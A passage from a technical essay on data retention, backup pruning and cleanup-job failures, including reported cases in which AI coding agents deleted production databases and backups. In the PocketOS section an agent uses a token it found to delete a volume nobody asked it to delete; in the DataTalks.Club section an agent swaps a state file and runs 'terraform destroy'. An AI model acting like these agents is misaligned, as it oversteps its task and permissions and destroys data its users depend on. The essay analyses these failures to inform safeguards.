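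Iceberg tables also accumulate files that no metadata refers to, for example after a failed write. Starburst's *How Table Maintenance Affects Iceberg Snapshots* demonstrates a command that deletes such files once they are older than a threshold, and lowers the minimum threshold to make the demonstration work. Lowering it on a live table is risky because the command could delete files that a running job has written but not yet linked to the table.

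### Rolling back to software that is gone

Operators often deal with a faulty release by returning to the previous one, usually with a single command. The command needs the previous release's program files and a record of how that release was set up. Separate cleanup jobs may delete the files and the record.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, keeps the ten previous revisions of a program's setup by default. Even a trivial change can create a revision. If an agent tries eleven different configurations in an afternoon, Kubernetes will have deleted its record of the one that worked that morning.

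A revision also names a *container image*, the package that holds the program and what it needs to run, but the image is stored in a registry, a separate service with its own cleanup rules. The registry usually has no record of which revisions Kubernetes keeps, so a rule that deletes images after 30 days may remove one that a revision still names. The rollback command then changes the settings, but a server without a local copy of the image cannot start the program. Stable programs are most at risk because their last good release may well be more than 30 days old.

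Deleting only unnamed images is not always safe either. An image that supports several processor types is often an index that refers to a separate image for each type, and those images may have no names. A cleanup script that checks names but does not follow references will delete them and leave the index with references to images that no longer exist.

NixOS, a version of Linux, applies the same idea to a whole computer. Each new configuration becomes a *generation*, and users can return to earlier ones from the startup menu. Generations count as roots, so an ordinary collection leaves them intact. With the option `-d`, the collection command first deletes all old generations and then everything that only they used. The startup menu may still list them until the next rebuild, much as Delta Lake's history lists versions that nobody can read.

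### Holds and what they cost

A hold prevents these losses by adding a root for the collector or by delaying collection. In Git, the simplest hold is a tag, a permanent name for a commit. If a supervisor tags the current state before an agent starts work, no reset or expiry can make that commit unreachable while the tag exists. For larger installations, Git can run a command chosen by the operator before it removes unreachable objects. Git then treats the objects listed by the command, and everything they refer to, as recent. If the command fails, Git halts the operation, so a broken hold does not lead to deletion.

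Lakekeeper, a catalogue service for Iceberg tables, skips automatic expiration for any table with the setting `gc.enabled=false`. It also raises retention periods below 24 hours to 24 hours and logs a warning, but a table property can turn off this minimum. An agent with permission to edit table properties could therefore remove the protection against its own mistakes, so a supervisor who relies on a hold should make sure the agent cannot release it.

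In CockroachDB, a job such as a backup records a *protected timestamp*, and the collector keeps every row version needed to read the database as of that time. The job releases the record when it finishes. Without this protection, if a backup took longer than the normal retention period, the collector could delete old versions before the backup had read them.

PostgreSQL has a similar hold, called a *replication slot*, which keeps log segments until a standby server has received them. GitLab's 2017 outage began after its main database server had removed segments that a lagging standby still needed.

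How much space a hold takes depends on how the system stores old versions. A Git tag takes extra space only for objects that nothing else uses. A protected timestamp can take far more, because the collector also has to keep the versions written after the protected moment. If a database replaces 50 gigabytes of data a day, a hold forgotten for 30 days adds about 1.5 terabytes. Queries may also slow down, because the database has to read past the old versions. A forgotten replication slot can fill the disk and stop the database.

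Limits prevent this, but they bring back the original risk. CockroachDB can limit how long a paused job that exports changes may hold back the collector. After that, the job fails and the collector can proceed. PostgreSQL can limit how much log a slot retains, and a standby that falls further behind may then need a complete new copy of the database. Operators who set either limit decide in advance to lose history rather than run out of disk space.

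A sensible hold on an agent's work lasts until someone has reviewed the changes, and it has a named owner who gets a warning before it expires. If the data is personal, the hold also needs a maximum length, because it keeps all the records, including those of people who have asked for erasure.

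## Backup pruning and cleanup jobs that delete data still needed

Backup stores need garbage collection too, because most backup programs save space by letting restore points share data. Removing one restore point can then damage others.

### Chains of incremental backups

An *incremental backup* copies only what has changed since the previous backup. To restore Thursday's state, the program loads the last full copy and applies every later increment in order, up to Thursday's. If one increment is missing or unreadable, the program can restore only the states before it.

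Suppose each backup is readable with probability p, independently of the others. A restore that needs n of them then succeeds with probability pⁿ. Google's example of a three-year-old full backup with daily additions has over 1,000 links. Even if only one backup in 10,000 is bad, a restore to the latest state fails about one time in ten. Regular full copies shorten the chain:

| New full copy | Longest chain | Success if 1 in 10,000 is bad | Success if 1 in 1,000 is bad |
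|---|---|---|---|
| None for 1,000 days | 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
| Yearly | 365 | 96% | 69% |
| Every 30 days | 30 | 99.7% | 97% |
| Weekly | 7 | 99.93% | 99.3% |

The newest restore point, which staff usually want, depends on the most links.

Real faults tend to cluster, for example when one damaged tape holds several backups. For the same p, clustering makes a single chain more likely to survive than the formula predicts, but makes a second chain on the same equipment less useful. Google advises organisations that cannot replicate every backup to place successive backups at different sites and write them with built-in redundancy. Without the redundancy, spreading one chain over three sites would be a mistake, because a restore would need all three to be working.

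A chain also limits what a cleanup job may delete. If a company makes a full copy every week and an increment on the other days, it must keep backups for up to 13 days to be able to restore any of the last seven. A job that deletes every backup file older than seven days will sometimes remove a full copy and leave six increments that no program can restore.

### Stores in which backups share blocks

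Many newer programs, including restic, Borg, Duplicacy and Proxmox Backup Server, avoid chains by *deduplication*. They cut files into blocks, name each block by a code calculated from its contents, and store identical blocks only once. A restore point is a list of blocks, so an operator can remove restore points in any order. But if a file has not changed for a month, 30 daily restore points share a single copy of it, and damage to one of its blocks spoils the file in all 30.

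Deleting a backup in restic takes two commands. According to *Removing backup snapshots*, `forget` removes a restore point from the list, and `prune` then deletes the data that only the removed restore points used. In Proxmox's *Maintenance Tasks*, by contrast, pruning removes only the list entry, and garbage collection deletes the data blocks.

Restic's prune command starts from the remaining restore points and finds the blocks they use, much as Git's garbage collector starts from its roots. But restic bundles many blocks into each stored file, so some files are only partly used. It either keeps these files whole or rewrites them without the unused blocks, and by default it allows up to 5% unused data. It writes the new files and updates the index before deleting the old files.

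In the restic manual's example, an operator runs `forget` on one of five restore points. The list shrinks to four, but the store stays the same size until a prune removes 74 blocks and leaves 16. Before the prune, the operator can still recover the data, although the manual warns that this is messy and loses some metadata. If `forget` runs with an option that starts the prune immediately, the operator loses that chance.

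It would make sense to let an agent remove entries from the backup list with `forget`, and to run `prune` only after a person has checked the result. Permissions alone cannot enforce this, because both commands need full rights to delete from the store, so the agent would have to ask a separate program to run `forget` on its behalf.

A retention policy can also remove the wrong restore points. If a policy keeps three weekly restore points, restic keeps the latest one from each calendar week. An attacker who can add backups but not delete them could add an empty one to each of those weeks, dated slightly later than the real one. The administrator's next cleanup would then delete the real backups and keep the empty ones. An agent could cause a similar loss by accident if it damaged files on a Sunday afternoon and made a backup that evening, because the policy would keep the damaged version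 for that week. Restic's manual recommends keeping every restore point from a set period, which helps until that period runs out.

### When a backup and a prune overlap

Even a correct policy can destroy a new backup if the prune runs at the wrong moment:

1. At 01:00, a backup starts. It reaches a file whose only block, X, is already in the store because an old restore point used it, so it skips the upload.
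2. At 01:10, after an operator has removed that old restore point, a prune looks for blocks in use. The running backup has not saved its list yet, so no list contains X.
3. At 01:20, the prune deletes X.
4. At 01:40, the backup saves its list, which includes X, and reports success.

The new restore point is listed like any other, but one of its files is gone. The same accident happens to object C in Git. Duplicacy's *Lock free deduplication algorithm* calls deletion under these conditions "a hard problem". The four programs use three different safeguards.

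The simplest safeguard is a *lock*, a marker in the store that keeps other programs out. Backups in restic can run side by side, but a prune needs the store to itself, so no backup can finish during a prune. Pruning a large store can take a long time, and operators have to schedule around it. Locks also have to expire, or a crashed computer would block the store forever. According to documentation quoted in the restic forum thread *Risks/consequences of prune when backup in progress or vice versa*, restic treats a lock as abandoned after 30 minutes. The Borg 2 beta source code that Debian publishes has the same default.

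Restic's *Stricter repository lock handling* describes a bug caused by expiring locks. A laptop could go to sleep in the middle of a backup and stop renewing its lock. Another computer could then clear the expired lock and run a prune, which deleted everything the unfinished backup had uploaded because no restore point referred to it yet. When the laptop woke up, it continued the backup without checking that it still held the lock, and saved an incomplete restore point. Since version 0.15.0, released in January 2023, restic cancels a command that fails to renew its lock in time.

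Proxmox Backup Server's garbage collector updates the access time of every block that a restore point uses, and later deletes blocks whose access time is too old. Lauterer (2020) explained in a change to the manual that Linux file systems commonly save work by updating access times only if the last access was at least 24 hours ago, so the recorded time can be up to a day out of date. The collector therefore spares anything accessed in the last 24 hours and 5 minutes. According to a reply in the Proxmox forum thread *Garbage Collection*, the collector could destroy backups without this wait. It also accounts for the start time of the oldest backup still running.

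The method fails if the storage does not record access times. A reply in *Understanding PBS garbage notification*, another thread in the forum, points out that the collector sets these times explicitly and that normal file systems always record such updates. The reply calls a file system that silently ignores them "pretty broken". On such a system, blocks that every restore point needs would look unused. In February 2025, Proxmox (2025) posted patches that make the collector check whether the storage records the update. Before that, the collector relied on the customer's storage to record it, without checking.

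Duplicacy deletes unused blocks in two steps and needs no lock. It first renames them as *fossils*. New backups treat a fossil as missing and upload the block again, but a restore can still read it. Duplicacy permanently deletes the fossils only after every computer that uses the store has finished a new backup, because any backup that was running during the first step must have saved its list of blocks by then. If one of those lists includes a fossil, Duplicacy turns it back into an ordinary block.

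A programmer building a version of this method wrote in *Duplicacy paper data loss* that the published description could still lose data in two situations. In one, a process marks fossils while another is deleting them, and the deleting process removes a block that a restore point uses. The programmer was objecting to the published design, not reporting lost backups, but the risk is a good reason to let only one computer prune a shared store. Restic's manual recommends running `check` after any prune to look for damage to the store's internal structure.

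### How Google Music's deletion program outgrew its timing

In the Google Music incident of 2012, the danger came from the timing within a single program, and it increased as the service grew. Engineers had redesigned the deletion program because the old one was too slow for the volume of data. One stage removed the reference from a track's record to its audio file, and a later stage removed the audio. Like Duplicacy, Google had separated marking from destruction, but the only check it describes before letting the audio stage go ahead is that nobody had noticed a problem after the first run of the reference stage.

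Google gives a general example of the fault. Programs of this kind often work on temporary copies of the data to reduce the load on the live service. Suppose one stage is set to start three hours after the previous one, on the assumption that the previous stage will have finished by then. Once the data has grown enough that the earlier stage takes longer than three hours, the later stage reads some records too soon. This affects a tiny fraction of records at first, but the fraction grows with the data. The affected records vary by chance, so the fault is hard to reproduce. A test on a small set of data would probably miss it, because every stage would finish in time.

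The developers of Google Music had allowed wide margins. When the earlier stages slowed down, they changed the program to speed it up so that it would still meet the privacy requirements, which made wrong deletions more likely. The redesign made them even more likely, until the fault occurred regularly.

A month after the first run, a user reported skipped tracks, and engineers at first suspected a streaming problem. On 7 March, one of them found that a track's record had lost its audio reference. The obvious repair was to restore the reference, but the engineer looked for the cause and traced it to the deletion program. A hastily written job counted about 600,000 wrongly removed references, but it made some simplifications, so the true number could have been higher.

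Google's most experienced reliability engineers began the recovery while the developers looked for the fault. The developers lost time on a wrong theory that another storage service had supplied bad data. The recovery team matched the lost tracks to backups and the backups to tapes, using a tool that Google had tried out in a disaster exercise a few weeks earlier. The tape software could not handle a restore of 1.5 petabytes at once, so the team divided it into 5,475 jobs. Typing the commands for these jobs at one a minute would have taken more than three days, so the engineers wrote a program to submit them.

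Four hours after the last request, the system produced a list of 5,337 tapes to fetch from offsite storage. Trucks delivered them over the next eight hours. Technicians emptied thousands of slots in the tape libraries and loaded the new tapes by hand. Earlier exercises had shown that loading by hand was hundreds of times faster than the vendors' robotic methods.

By the morning of 10 March, the team had copied 74% of the 436,223 tracks that existed on tape. The storage vendor had left out 1,862 tapes, and 17 of those delivered, about one in 200, were bad. At this rate, a restore that needed every one of 5,337 tapes would have had practically no chance of success. Google could still recover the data because it had written redundant data to further tapes, which more trucks now brought. A day later, over 99.95% of the restore was complete. The recovery took five days instead of the estimated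 two, and an unrelated failure then occupied the Google Music team for two days before it could give users their tracks back.

The other 161,000 or so tracks were not on tape. Google's tape service assumed that the original data would stay in place until the backup was complete, as Blum explains in *Solidifying The Cloud*, but the deletion program removed these tracks before then. Tracks that Google could not replace with store copies had to be uploaded again from users' devices, which took more than a week and could work only if the device still had the file.

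### Cleanup jobs aimed at the wrong data

In 2021, a command meant to delete old log files deleted research data at Kyoto University. The university's supercomputer kept users' files on a storage system called /LARGE0 and regularly copied them to a second one. The supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), maintained the backup script, which included a command to delete log files older than ten days. When HPE improved the script, it renamed a variable that set where the command searched for files.

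HPE then installed the new version over the old one while the old one was running. The program that executes such scripts reads them from disk piece by piece, so it ran the beginning of the old version and then continued from the middle of the new one. The renamed variable had no value, so the command searched the users' files instead of the log folder. The Stack's *HPE software update wipes 77TB from Japanese supercomputer* quotes a translation of HPE's letter, in which the company admits it was unaware of this side effect and accepts full responsibility. Both versions may have been correct on their own, so testing the new one from start to finish would not have exposed the danger.

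According to Kyoto University's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021), the deletions ran from 17:32 on 14 December to 12:43 on 16 December and removed about 34 million files (77 terabytes) belonging to 14 research groups. Nobody had changed any of these files since 3 December, and a group might not open finished data like this for months. Four of the groups could not recover their files from the backup.

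Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems* shows that /LARGE0 held the original files, not backups as The Stack describes. The backup was a mirror, and each synchronisation removed files that were no longer in the original. Gizchina's *Japan's Kyoto University Lost 77TB Important Data Because Of Hewlett Packard Japan* (2021) translates the university's explanation that it could not restore areas where a backup had run after the files disappeared. This affected four groups, whose files would have stayed in the mirror longer if the backup had been delayed.

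To prevent a repeat, the university stopped all backups after the incident, which left users without new backups for about six weeks. It resumed them in stages from 31 January. The new program omits HPE's faulty deletion step and keeps files for about a week after they disappear from the original. The university still advises users to keep copies of important files on another system.

Microsoft's accident in Brazil on 24 May 2023 also began with a cleanup job. Engineers working on Azure DevOps, a service for managing software projects, sometimes take snapshots of live databases to investigate problems, and a daily job deletes old snapshots. According to Microsoft's account, quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft Azure outage in Brazil caused by typo*, developers replacing an outdated software library changed many commands in one large, mechanical edit. In the snapshot job, they replaced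 the command that deletes a database with one that deletes the server hosting it. The job then deleted a server that held 17 production databases as well as the snapshot.

Microsoft had first run the new version internally without trouble, because no snapshot there was old enough for the job to delete, so the faulty line never ran. A test of a cleanup job therefore has to include something that is due for deletion and something nearby that must be kept.

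Microsoft lost no data, but the outage lasted over ten hours. Its engineers knew of the problem within 20 minutes and found the cause at 16:04 UTC, almost four hours after the start, according to Hale's *Major Microsoft Azure outage was caused by a simple typo*. Customers of Azure's database service, including Microsoft's own DevOps team, could not restore a deleted server themselves, and getting help from the database team took about an hour. Some databases had an older type of backup that staff had to copy to another region, which added several hours. The web servers then kept restarting, with a warm-up of about 90 minutes each time. The few that were ready took all the traffic and became overloaded, so engineers blocked all users while the rest warmed up.

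A supervisor who asked an agent only whether backups existed would have approved this job, and would have been right that the data was safe. WinBuzzer's *Major Microsoft Azure Outage in Brazil Caused by Typo* (2023) reports that Microsoft now tests the job against real Azure resources, keeps snapshots on different servers from the production databases, and locks important resources against deletion.

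### What an alarm on the deletion rate can catch

After the Google Music incident, Google extended its monitoring to detect mass deletions before users do. Engineers are often reluctant to set alarms on deletions because the number per user varies so much. Google suggests tracking the total deletion rate across all users instead, and alerting when it passes an extreme threshold, such as ten times the observed 95th percentile (the rate exceeded only 5% of the time).

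If a service deletes fewer than 50,000 items in 95% of hours, the alarm sounds at 500,000 an hour. This would quickly reveal a program that empties a large store. But a fault that adds 400,000 deletions to each ordinary hour stays below the threshold and removes 9.6 million items a day. Google's example of a slow fault, ten rows a minute, adds only 600 deletions an hour. A fault that worsens gradually can raise the threshold, because the wrong deletions are counted in the normal rate.

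The 34 million files at Kyoto disappeared at an average of almost 800,000 an hour, so an alarm might well have caught the deletions if it had counted them in the storage system itself. In Brazil, the job deleted one server with one command. An agent can also drop a database table with a single command, regardless of how many rows it contains. The alarm therefore has to count the rows, files or databases that disappear, and it sounds only after the damage has begun. It shortens the detection delay but doesn't help recover the data if the undo window has already closed.

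Checking the reason for each deletion would catch slower faults. Google Music was supposed to remove tracks only at a user's request, so the daily count of tracks removed without a request should have been zero. Even a few hundred would have exposed the fault, whatever the total deletion rate. A cleanup job could similarly list what it is about to delete and stop if the list contains anything other than log files or old snapshots.

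## Deletions that take the backups with them

Microsoft lost no data when its cleanup job deleted 17 production databases in Brazil, because the backups remained after the server was deleted. In each of two incidents in early 2026, an AI agent's command deleted both the live data and every recent backup the owner could see.

### What ties a backup to the live data

A backup can be lost along with the data because both are on the same storage, because the same permissions cover both, or because the system deletes the backup whenever someone deletes the original.

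The plainest case is a backup stored in the same place as the original. Git normally keeps a project's history in a hidden folder inside the project, so deleting the project folder also deletes every saved version. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, describes such a loss in September 2026, based on an account that nobody has independently verified. A developer had told an agent to change only a test copy of some files. A Windows feature that makes one folder point to another apparently led the agent to treat the originals as part of the copy. The agent deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, along with the local Git history.

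Moving a backup to other equipment does not protect it from deletion if the same permissions still cover it. Programs often identify themselves with a *token*, a string of characters that works like a password. A backup in another city is safe from a fire that destroys the database, but an agent can still delete both if its token allows it.

A shared *lifecycle* is harder to notice. Many systems treat a backup as part of the database it came from and delete the two together, which programmers call a cascading delete. This avoids paying indefinitely for backups of discarded test databases. But the link has no effect while the database exists, so administrators can restore from such backups every week without trouble and find out only after a deletion that the backups went too.

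Extra copies do little against a command that deletes them all. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of losing any one copy to a separate fault, and a chance c of a single command deleting every copy. With n copies, counting the live data, its chance of losing everything in a year is

c + (1 − c) × 0.01ⁿ

| Copies | If no command can delete them all | If c is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.5% |
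| 2 | 0.01% | 0.51% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.50% |

With a shared command, the third copy adds almost no protection, and the company can improve its chances only by reducing c. The figures are invented, but c can easily be this high. If an agent runs 1,000 commands a year with full permissions and one command in 200,000 is disastrous, c is about 0.5%. Ten such agents would raise it to about 5%.

### PocketOS and Railway

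In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was hosted by Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a single call had deleted the production database and "all volume-level backups" in nine seconds. A volume is a virtual disk that holds a service's data.

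Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account of the steps:

1. The agent was working on an unrelated problem and treated deleting a volume as part of the fix.
2. It found a Railway token stored on the user's machine. The token was valid for everything in the account.
3. It used the token to send one request, `volumeDelete`, with the identifier of the production volume.
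4. Railway's API, the interface through which programs give it commands, accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately.
5. The deletion cascaded to the backups, which then looked unavailable in the dashboard, the web page where customers manage their services.

A person who deleted the same volume in the dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The API had no such delay, because scripts that install and update software had always relied on it to carry out commands immediately. The safeguard therefore didn't cover agents that send commands directly to the API.

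The token also gave far more access than the task required. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and customers can limit a project token to a single environment, such as testing. The company concedes that its design did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option produced too broad a token. A token limited to the test environment could not have deleted the production volume.

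Crane and Railway disagree on what happened to the backups. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026), Crane said they were on the same volume as the live data. Railway instead describes backups that shared a lifecycle with the live data, so the cascading delete hid them from the customer. Railway also says it keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite for every customer, including those who have not configured backups. Abdelwahab did not specify in the post which copy the recovered data came from.

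The disagreement made little difference to PocketOS at first, because it could not restore the database either way. With the newer backups gone, the team began to rebuild records by hand from outside systems, and Crane spent hours with customers reconstructing their bookings. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had indicated in its first messages that it could not recover the database or any backups.

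Sources also differ on how long the data was missing. Tom's Hardware's *Claude powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) shows Crane's post, dated Saturday, 25 April. Crane wrote that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon", so on Friday, 24 April, and announced the recovery in a message dated Monday, 27 April. Allowing for time zones, the data was missing for at least two days and at most about three and a half. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, gives an outage of 30 hours. An outage of that length would have ended on Saturday night, so it cannot be the time until Railway recovered the data.

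### A warning eleven days earlier

Railway's staff already knew about the gap between the dashboard and the API. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked the company's support forum for help after making the same call on 13 April. Two volumes were attached to the same folder, which stopped the database from starting. The customer tried to remove one with `volumeDelete` and picked the one with the production data. They asked for any restore point from before 20:40 UTC that day, even a low-level copy from Railway's own infrastructure.

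An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation warned, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The employee did not offer recovery or mention disaster backups. A bot later marked the thread as solved because nobody had posted in it for a while. The customer had also opened a duplicate thread, so the case may have ended better elsewhere.

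The weakness was in the service and not peculiar to agents, since in the earlier case a human customer chose the wrong volume. But an agent makes such an accident more likely. The customer knew that the call would permanently delete a volume and was trying to choose the right one, whereas nobody had told the agent at PocketOS to delete anything.

Railway changed the API within days of the PocketOS incident. Its *Changelog #0288* announces that volumes deleted through the API are now soft-deleted for 48 hours, and cites the agent's deletion as the reason. Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups themselves, so their lifetime is less closely tied to the volume's.

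This would have saved PocketOS, which noticed its loss almost immediately. It is less useful for data that nobody looks at every day, because a deletion on Friday evening might not be noticed until Monday morning, after the 48 hours have passed.

### DataTalks.Club and the old state file

Two months earlier, a similar accident had destroyed the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses in data engineering and related subjects. The platform's owner, alexeyondata, describes the accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. The platform's database ran on AWS and held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

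The owner managed it with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a written description. Terraform keeps a *state file*, a list of the real resources it manages. The command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list. Swapping the state file therefore changes what the command will delete, even though the command looks the same.

On the evening of 26 February 2026, the owner wanted to move a different website to AWS. The agent, Claude Code, advised keeping the two projects separate, but the owner put both into one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The state file, Terraform's record of existing resources, was still on an old computer, so Terraform began to create everything again. The owner saw the long list of resources, stopped the process and asked the agent to remove only the duplicates.

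While the agent was doing this, the owner copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the duplicates with the original resources. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. It then reported that it could not finish the cleanup one resource at a time and would run `terraform destroy` because this would be cleaner. The owner thought this made sense and let the agent go ahead. At around 23:00, the command deleted the database, the private network and the servers.

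AWS had made a snapshot every night at 02:00, but the owner could find none of them. The event log still recorded that night's backup, but the backup itself was gone. AWS support later confirmed that the request had included an instruction to delete the snapshots along with the database. The snapshots were on AWS's storage, not the owner's computer, but they belonged to the database and were deleted with it.

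To get an answer within an hour, the owner upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to the monthly bill. About 40 minutes after the owner opened a new ticket, support found a snapshot that did not appear in the owner's console. A call of up to an hour followed, and the engineer passed the problem to an internal team. AWS restored the snapshot about 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows.

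If the snapshot was from Thursday at 02:00, the platform lost up to 21 hours of submissions, a small loss compared with what the owner had feared. The owner had started to plan how to continue the course then in progress without the data, but the records of older courses would have been permanently lost.

The owner now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, has moved the state file to shared storage, and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. A nightly job tests whether the backup can be restored. The most direct safeguard is to read the list of resources that `terraform destroy` is about to delete, which would have included the production database. The owner now reviews every such plan by hand.

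### Why a provider's hidden copy is luck

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both recovered their data from copies they could not access themselves. These recoveries do not show that cloud providers always have another copy. Nobody had promised either customer that such a copy would exist, or specified how old it would be or how long it would be kept. The customers also had no way to test before the accidents whether the copies were usable.

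Railway's record shows how uncertain recovery is. Two customers made the same call in the same month. One got the data back after the story spread on social media and the chief executive became involved, while the other was told that the deletion was permanent. The publicity may not have caused the difference, because the two volumes could have had different backups, but a customer cannot plan on publicity or on a usable backup happening to exist.

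Providers also keep these copies for other purposes. Railway lists hardware failure, natural disasters and the loss of a data centre. When a customer deletes data, the provider may delete it from such a copy too after a short delay. This is reasonable, because customers who delete personal data expect the provider to destroy it. But the more thoroughly a provider does so, the less likely it is to have a forgotten copy when a customer needs one.

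Some copies that only support staff can reach are more dependable because their limits are published. BigQuery keeps data for an extra seven days and SharePoint keeps backups for 14 days, so an organisation can include these periods in its calculation of the undo window, along with the time support takes to answer. It should not count undocumented copies. A supervisor who approved an agent's deletion because "AWS probably still has it" would have been right in February, but would have had no evidence.

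### A lost television edit and a professor's notes

After an accident at a Swedish television production in October 2026, the broadcaster TV4 had to postpone a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* about a month before its premiere. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises the first report, by the newspaper *Aftonbladet*. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that the production company had let an AI agent into the server with the finished edit, and that the agent had deleted the whole project beyond recovery, destroying many hundreds of days of work.

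TV4 at first confirmed only a technical breakdown. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the show by mistake and that no AI was involved. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said that a backup had failed. TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, but the case should not count as an agent's mistake, because the claim that an agent deleted the show rests on anonymous sources and nobody has published evidence for it.

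It is still a useful example of a missing restore point, because in both versions nobody could bring the edit back. TV4 has not explained how the backup failed. The deletion may have removed the backup, or the backup may have been unusable for some time. The raw footage survived but contained none of the editors' work. The team could cut the show again, but this pushed the premiere into 2027.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, was luckier. He asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. The agent deleted the current term's syllabus and the class notes from 2023, and it did not correct the one wrong page reference it had found. Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026) dates Baude's post about it to 5 November. In the post, which PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026) reproduces, Baude wrote that the deletion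 had happened the day before.

Baude recovered all the files from the version history in Dropbox, a service that copies a user's files to its own servers and keeps earlier versions for a limited time. The current copy on those servers would not have helped, because such services normally copy deletions too, as a database replica does.

The deletion was also detected unusually quickly. According to Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), the agent reported the deletion before Baude had noticed it, and asked whether Baude could restore the files through Dropbox or wanted it to try. An agent that reports its mistakes promptly leaves nearly the whole undo window for the repair. But a supervisor can't rely on this, because an agent that has misread its task may not recognise the result as a mistake.

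Cross concludes that the safety net has to be outside the agent's reach, and describes Dropbox's version history as such a net. The general lesson is sound, but the version history may have been within the agent's reach, even though it survived. Nobody has disclosed which program Baude used to give Claude access to the files. If the agent could have carried out the restore itself, as it offered to do, it may have had some access to Dropbox, and perhaps to the command that permanently deletes old versions.

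### Deletion protection

*Deletion protection* is a setting that blocks the deletion of a resource until someone turns the setting off. The owner of DataTalks.Club has switched it on in both Terraform and AWS. It would probably have stopped the command in February, because neither the owner nor the agent meant to delete the production database.

Anyone with permission to change the database's settings can remove the protection, as the owner acknowledges, and then delete the database with a second command. The protection still helps a person who has made a slip, because the refusal gives them a reason to stop and check. It is a weaker obstacle to an agent, which may treat the refusal as one more error to solve. AWS's error message even includes instructions to disable the protection and try again. Supervisors should therefore not give agents permission to change the setting, and should arrange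 for a person to be alerted when a deletion is refused.

Deletion protection covers only the resource itself. An agent can still log in to a protected database and delete all its tables.

### A separate account

Storing backups in an account the agent has no credentials for breaks the permission link and usually the storage link. The account must have separate permissions, not just a separate name. A second Railway workspace would not have put PocketOS's backups out of the agent's reach, because the token the agent found was valid in every workspace of the account.

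In that case, nobody had given the agent the token for its task, but it found the token in a file. To learn what an agent could delete, a supervisor therefore has to check every password and token the agent could read on the machine where it works. If the keys to the backup and production accounts are in the same folder, separate accounts don't protect the backups from an agent that can read that folder.

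If the production system sends its backups to the second account, it needs permission to write there, which often includes permission to overwrite or delete. It is safer for the backup account to fetch the data, using read-only access to the production system. Even then, the company has to keep earlier versions, or the copy will repeat every deletion, as Kyoto University's mirror did.

Backups in a separate account may still be deleted along with the production database, because Terraform can manage several accounts at once. If the backup account and the database are in the same state file, one `terraform destroy` can delete both. For this reason, the owner of DataTalks.Club now keeps some backups outside Terraform's state file.

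### Unalterable storage

Immutable storage keeps a copy from being changed or deleted before a set date. Amazon's S3 storage service offers it in two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can still delete the copy early, but in compliance mode nobody can, not even the account owner. Compliance mode therefore gives much stronger protection than a setting that an administrator can turn off, because even an agent with full permissions cannot delete the copy.

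It has weaknesses of its own:

- The lock expires, and after that the copy is no safer than any other.
- Closing the whole account can destroy even copies in compliance mode, which is a reason to combine the lock with a separate account.
- If the copy is encrypted, whoever deletes the key makes it unreadable without touching it. The key needs at least as much protection as the backup.
- The lock preserves whatever the backup job wrote, including damaged data.

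The owner of DataTalks.Club now keeps earlier versions of stored files in S3, which is a milder form of the same idea. If someone deletes a file, its previous versions remain, and AWS won't delete a storage area that isn't empty. But a user with enough permissions can delete all the versions and then the storage area, and Terraform has an option that does this automatically.

A compliance-mode lock protects backups because nobody can shorten it, but this is also its main drawback. If someone sets a period of ten years by mistake, the company has to pay for the storage until the period ends. Locked copies also limit how soon an organisation can erase personal data. An agent with permission to write to such a store can run up a large bill that nobody can stop by deleting files.

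### Soft delete on every path

Soft delete protects against accidents only if it covers every way of deleting something. Railway applied it to deletions made in the dashboard but not to those made through the API, which is how PocketOS's database was lost. SharePoint has a similar gap, since a program can delete a file without sending it to a recycle bin. To check a service, an administrator has to list every way of deleting data: the web page, the API, the command line, the deletion of a parent such as a project or an account, and any automatic cleanup. Each needs a test with disposable data, because the documentation for one may not apply to another.

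An agent can destroy data without deleting the volume that holds it, for example by overwriting a file with an empty one or deleting every row of a database. Railway's 48-hour delay does not start in these cases, because nobody has asked to delete a volume. An agent may also have permission to shorten the delay or empty the trash, which ends the protection early.

People can also cancel a pending deletion only if they can see it. After the API change, a customer, meirelon, posted *Detached volumes can't be deleted* on Railway's forum, reporting that deletions seemed to have no effect. Each command returned success, but the volume stayed in the list, so the customer repeated the deletion several times. The volume was still in the 48-hour period before its deletion. It did not appear in the dashboard, which shows volumes only as part of the services that use them, because it no longer belonged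 to any service.

The customer wanted the volume gone, so the confusion did no harm. But someone who had deleted the wrong volume would have seen no sign in the dashboard that they could still save it. Railway had e-mailed a link for restoring the volume, so recovery depended on someone reading that message within two days. If the same agent also sorts the owner's mail, it might file the message as a routine notice.

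## Backups that stop working without anyone noticing

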